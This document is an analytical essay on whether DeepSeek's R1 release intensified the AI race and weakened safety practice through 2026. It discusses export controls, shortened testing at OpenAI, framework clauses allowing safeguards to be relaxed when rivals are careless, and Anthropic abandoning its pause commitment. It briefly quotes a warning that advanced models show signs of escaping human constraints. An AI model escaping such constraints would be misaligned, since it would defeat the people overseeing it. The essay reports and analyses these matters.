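Whether sharing a model is the best way to compete depends on the company. Sharing can attract developers and undercut a rival that charges for its model, and Commey notes that these benefits may lead a company to publish too much when other people suffer the harm from misuse. But a company that has spent heavily on a model may want to charge for it. Amodei told Schneider that companies that start with open weights often stop releasing them when they need to make a profit. Meta has since moved partly in that direction. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes its commitment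 to open weights as blurred, with open and proprietary releases side by side.

Some advocates of openness made national rivalry part of their case. Soon after R1's release, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI* that open-source AI was here to stay but would not necessarily be American. By August 2026 Meta was also stressing the contest with China in its campaign for open models. Advocates who give the race as a reason to publish models can hardly deny that R1 intensified it.

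### Protecting the lead

At the end of January 2025, Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay addressed to people who thought R1 had made American limits on chip sales to China pointless. He first argued that DeepSeek's progress was roughly on trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year, so a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost a third or a quarter as much to train. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in training cost, so it would be "on trend" at about an eighth of their cost.

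Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30 million, V3's $5.6 million was a little under a fifth as much, which is well within the trend of falling training costs. The figures for Sonnet and for the yearly fall in cost come from Amodei, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. But his conclusion agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek was about six months behind.

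He found R1 less interesting than V3. Companies had only just begun to train models to reason, so a small amount of money still bought large gains and several companies could produce a good reasoning model. He expected this to end quickly as spending rose into the hundreds of millions of dollars. If he was right, R1 revealed a lead that was only temporarily small. Later evidence doesn't support that prediction. According to Commey, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. The tests measured only hacking ability, and the gap may differ for other skills.

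Amodei agreed almost completely with Bengio about the race. He told Schneider that if the United States and China were evenly matched, nothing would stop both from pressing ahead, but that with a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe. He also thought the open weights were mostly "a red herring", because R1 would have mattered about as much if DeepSeek had only sold access to it.

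Amodei wanted to restore the lead by keeping China from obtaining the millions of chips that he thought the most powerful models would need by 2026 or 2027. Bengio instead wanted governments to cooperate and enforce rules before autonomous systems become hard to control (TechRadar's *'AI Godfather' sounds the alarm on autonomous AI*). Chip controls have a practical advantage because the United States can impose them without China's consent. Amodei doubted that a treaty between two hostile powers would hold, but he thought one was worth pursuing even if it made things only 10% safer.

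Chip controls do nothing to ensure that the leader uses a larger lead to improve safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would all keep their chips and still be racing one another. Amodei answered that American law can bind all of them at once, so his remedy also needs regulation, at least in the United States. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the will to regulate exists. In reply to an earlier version of the argument by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, they write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want.

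The controls may also increase enmity. In the formula from Armstrong and colleagues, the front-runner chooses a safety level of 0.5 when the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.4. If controls double both, to 0.4 and 0.8, safety stays at 0.5. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that has fallen further behind is less willing to join a pause.

Commentators also disagreed about whether the export controls worked. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that they might be speeding up China's progress, since its engineers were learning to do more with fewer chips. Amodei replied to this kind of argument that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, and that the controls were meant to stop China from getting millions. Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, quoted in Transformer's *How to think about DeepSeek*, thought it was too soon for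 the controls to have had much effect.

Later evidence partly supports the critics. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers made their own copies, or "forks", of public software projects for language models. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. The timing does not prove that the controls caused either change, and neither change shows that China would have progressed more slowly with all the chips it wanted. The findings do suggest that controls may encourage open releases like R1, which is close to what LeCun had predicted.

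Amodei's and Bengio's remedies are compatible. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, also quoted in Transformer, wanted the United States to stay ahead while holding limited talks with China on keeping humans in control of AI. They pointed out that DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies had recently signed safety commitments similar to those that companies had made in Seoul.

### Whether there is a race

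Amodei told Schneider that, by default, the two countries would "race to build it as fast as they can". Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that this is happening. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and say that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a Chinese effort is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in the policies the story supports. They also doubt that the American government has consistently acted as if it were in a race, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

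R1 is some evidence for their view. A government that wanted to dominate others with AI would have a strong reason to keep its best model secret, and DeepSeek made R1 available to everyone, including the American military. But R1 was far from superintelligence, and China could publish models like it while planning to keep later ones secret. Public behaviour is also weak evidence of what a secretive government intends.

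Even if Rendall and colleagues are right, their argument addresses only part of Bengio's warning. They are writing about two states and superintelligence, while Bengio spoke about competitors in general. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek can compete for customers, and release models too early as a result, whatever the Chinese government wants. Rendall and colleagues also cite the model of Armstrong and colleagues and, like Bengio, expect a race to take time and money away from safety research.

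Their more important claim is that talk of a race can start one. China may not be racing now, but it may feel forced to if American leaders keep saying that it is. The race objection is consistent with this, since it depends on what competitors believe about one another. R1 could have reduced safety by leading enough people in Washington to believe that China was about to win. Andreessen's description of R1 as a "Sputnik moment" would then have contributed to the harm, as would a headline about an "AI arms race" above an interview with Bengio.

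It is hard to warn about an AI race without adding to it. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with China, and avoid provoking a contest. They think joint safety research might succeed even if treaties fail, because whoever first builds a superintelligent system would be more likely to know how to control it.

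## What companies and governments did next, 2025 to 2026

If Bengio was right, developers that thought DeepSeek was close behind them should have started releasing models faster and with less care after January 2025. Within a week of R1's release, OpenAI promised to speed up its releases. It is harder to show that R1 made any developer less careful, because several changes that look like effects of R1 began earlier or had other causes.

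### Faster releases

On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, Altman posted that R1 was an "impressive model" and that OpenAI would "deliver much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*. In the same post he welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", but did not say which. No other front-runner linked a faster release schedule to DeepSeek so explicitly.

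OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later. It had announced the model in December 2024 and planned to release it around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said o3-mini would ship in about two weeks. This schedule suggests that the release was not a response to R1, although the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described it as one. o3-mini came with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests.

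Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing reports, followed within three days and fits Bengio's warning better. It gave the public its first access to the full o3 model, but OpenAI released it without a system card. The Center for AI Safety thought this broke OpenAI's voluntary promise to publish safety evaluations with every significant new model. OpenAI told Transformer that it had tested the underlying model and checked whether browsing made it more dangerous. It was withholding the full card until the product was generally available, since at first only people paying $200 a month could use it.

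OpenAI published the tool's card on 25 February, about three weeks after releasing the tool. Outsiders therefore got the evidence late, but the delay does not show that OpenAI tested less. OpenAI did not give DeepSeek as the reason for the delay. Still, a company under less pressure could have waited three weeks and released the tool and the card together.

### The Paris Summit

The organisers of the Paris Summit wanted a non-binding statement of principles that both the United States and China would sign. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the Summit that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned against excessive regulation and against partnerships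 with authoritarian governments. Transformer reported that the Trump administration had stopped staff of the US AI Safety Institute from attending.

Bengio thought the Summit had missed an opportunity. He wrote on 11 February that AI posed major risks, and that these could arrive soon enough that world leaders needed to take them much more seriously.

R1 probably explains little of this. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released the model, and ordered a new plan for American dominance in AI three days later. Both decisions came before the market shock, so the administration had already chosen its direction when Trump called DeepSeek "a wakeup call for our industries". Britain objected partly because the statement did too little about security, which does not suggest a government neglecting risk in order to race.

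### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, said that evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 before its 2023 release but now sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called this reckless. Some researchers at the company said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping with biological weapons.

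OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, and pointed to automated tests and tests of nearly final versions of its models. Automation could shorten testing without making it worse. The company also wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A modest update to a model that testers already know needs less work than GPT-4 did. Neither point fully answers the testers, who complained about the quality of the tests as well as their length.

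City AM's account names Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as the rivals, but not DeepSeek. The comparison with GPT-4 covers two years, most of them before R1. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the testing of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week. OpenAI therefore seems to have made most of its cuts to testing time at least eight months before R1.

This history supports the general idea behind Bengio's warning more than his claim about R1. OpenAI was well ahead when it finished GPT-4, and it spent six months testing the model. By 2024 Google and Anthropic had caught up a good deal, and OpenAI's testing took days. Its shrinking lead is a plausible cause of the shorter testing, along with automation and smaller updates. But if OpenAI was already testing its models in a week before R1 came out, competition from DeepSeek could not shorten testing much further.

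### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

Large developers publish safety frameworks, rules on which safeguards a model needs at which level of capability. OpenAI's update of April 2025 added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It set four conditions:

- It would rigorously confirm that the risks in the wider world had changed.
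- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. In remarks quoted by Transformer, Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than nearly any other in Anthropic's tests for information about biological weapons, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". The clause would cover the release of a more dangerous model with R1's safeguards. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

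Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the update in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, thought competitive pressure governed the company's decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments but was glad overall that it had updated the framework. That week OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

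The clause does not mention DeepSeek or China, and similar exceptions predate R1. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company widened the exception in October 2024 to cover any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's revised framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of the rules may likewise depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish such frameworks before the Paris Summit, which explains why the revision appeared two weeks after R1.

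### The US AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan encourages open-source and open-weight AI on the grounds that American open models could become the standard in business and research worldwide and so have strategic value. It also calls for officials to check Chinese models for signs of censorship and Communist Party positions.

R1's influence on American policy is most plausible in the plan's treatment of open models as a field of national competition. Six months earlier, a Chinese company had shown how quickly an open-weight model could spread. But American companies and investors had been lobbying for open weights since well before R1, and Trump had ordered the plan before DeepSeek became front-page news.

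The plan also calls for research on how to understand and control AI systems, and for government tests of the most capable models for national security risks. It does not require developers to wait for the results.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

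Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. Meeting the strictest security standard, for instance, would probably require help from intelligence agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) that the change was mainly about design flaws. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop. He felt enormous pressure to find that models had not crossed it, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite since February 2025, the month after R1, so R1 may have played a part, but he had also joined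 Anthropic full-time that January with the policy as his main task.

If rivals will use a pause to get ahead, people have a reason to play down the evidence that would require one, which is a subtler effect of competition than a skipped test. Dropping the commitment to pause removes that temptation, but it also means that such evidence no longer requires a pause.

Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, were at first rather negative about the change but then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and they valued its new promises to publish regular risk reports and safety goals. They also noted that it had not lowered any safeguards. Their main remaining worry was that other companies would weaken their commitments without offering as much in return.

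### Which rivals Anthropic meant

Appendix A of the new policy sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Version 3.0 defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
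| All competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make strong arguments for safety | To match or exceed their level of risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards, the case Bengio had in mind, so Appendix A does not oblige Anthropic to wait in that situation. In the first row, Anthropic promises to be careful for as long as it is ahead, which comes close to making Bengio's argument company policy. This also resembles the formula in which the front-runner's safety rises with its lead. Under the second row, Anthropic's promise to delay still holds when a competitor is close, if that competitor is careful too. The formula leaves out this condition.

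Both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about other companies. Karnofsky admits that such evidence is very hard to get, especially about models that rivals use only internally. He describes these commitments as signals of intent rather than a solution.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps the same three situations and adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This narrows the gap in the table, but considering a pause is much weaker than promising one.

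Neither version names a competitor. Karnofsky wrote that some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity, but he declined to name them. DeepSeek could be one of them, as could several American companies. The text depends on who will soon have a highly capable model, regardless of where the company is based or whether it publishes its weights.

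In November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold for AI-assisted research, judging by what it expected from future models (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It did not think that its newest released model had met the threshold on its own. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

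When a highly capable model is imminent, the first row requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI and Google are so close that Anthropic would struggle to find such evidence.

### Calls to slow down in late 2026

By then Anthropic was also arguing for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers needed to "slow down enough" to get through the most dangerous period safely. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI improves itself. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. It had also announced a policy framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

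Amodei still rejected a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This reason is in line with his earlier case for chip controls, though he did not mention R1 when giving it. Money is another possible reason. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November in the largest share offering on record. New shareholders will expect growth whether or not a Chinese competitor exists. The day before the offering, a public statement that now has more than 1,000 signatories criticised the company's risk-taking.

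Trump's position was similar in form. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. That condition is the race objection applied to governments. However, his remark concerned China as a whole and came almost two years after R1.

The two governments were also talking, and Amodei praised the White House for agreeing with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In the same month as Trump's remark, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an explosion in their intelligence could threaten human survival. It does not bind any company, but it would be a surprising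 thing for the Party to publish if competition had made it stop paying attention to safety.

### Safeguards that developers added

Some developers became more careful after R1. In May 2025, despite the closer race, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against the theft of its models and their use for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it could do this alone and at reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a policy of this kind.

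The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The practice had spread since Anthropic published the first such framework less than two years earlier. The count doesn't show whether companies became more cautious, and it presumably includes OpenAI's update with its clause on rivals. When the report came out in February 2026, Bengio said the gap between the pace of AI progress and the ability to put effective safeguards in place remained a critical challenge. His concern had not eased in the year since R1, although this remark was about speed in general and did not blame competition.

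DeepSeek also added a safety analysis to its January R1 paper in the revised version, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The team rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when a separate filter screened its conversations. People who download the weights have to set up such a filter themselves. DeepSeek assessed its own model months after release, partly in response to the journal's reviewers, so the analysis is better evidence of the value of outside review than of caution before the launch.

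Moonshot, another Chinese company, is a stronger example. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Someone who accepted the race objection would not expect a company trying to catch up to do this. But Moonshot kept most of the improvement, and few ordinary customers choose a model for its skill at attacking computers.

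### Safety spending and the remaining lead

Spending would be a more direct measure of safety effort than the wording of a policy. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's gives yearly figures for the money, staff or computing power devoted to safety, so readers cannot tell from them whether safety effort fell after R1. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. Even with good figures, people would have to agree whether to compare the amount spent on safety or its share of the total budget. If a company doubled its safety budget while its total budget tripled, safety's share would fall by a third.

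Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier also estimated a gap of several months. All three measure different things, but they suggest that the gap Bengio worried about has neither closed nor widened much. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closer to one another than that, so each would have a close rival even if DeepSeek had never released R1.
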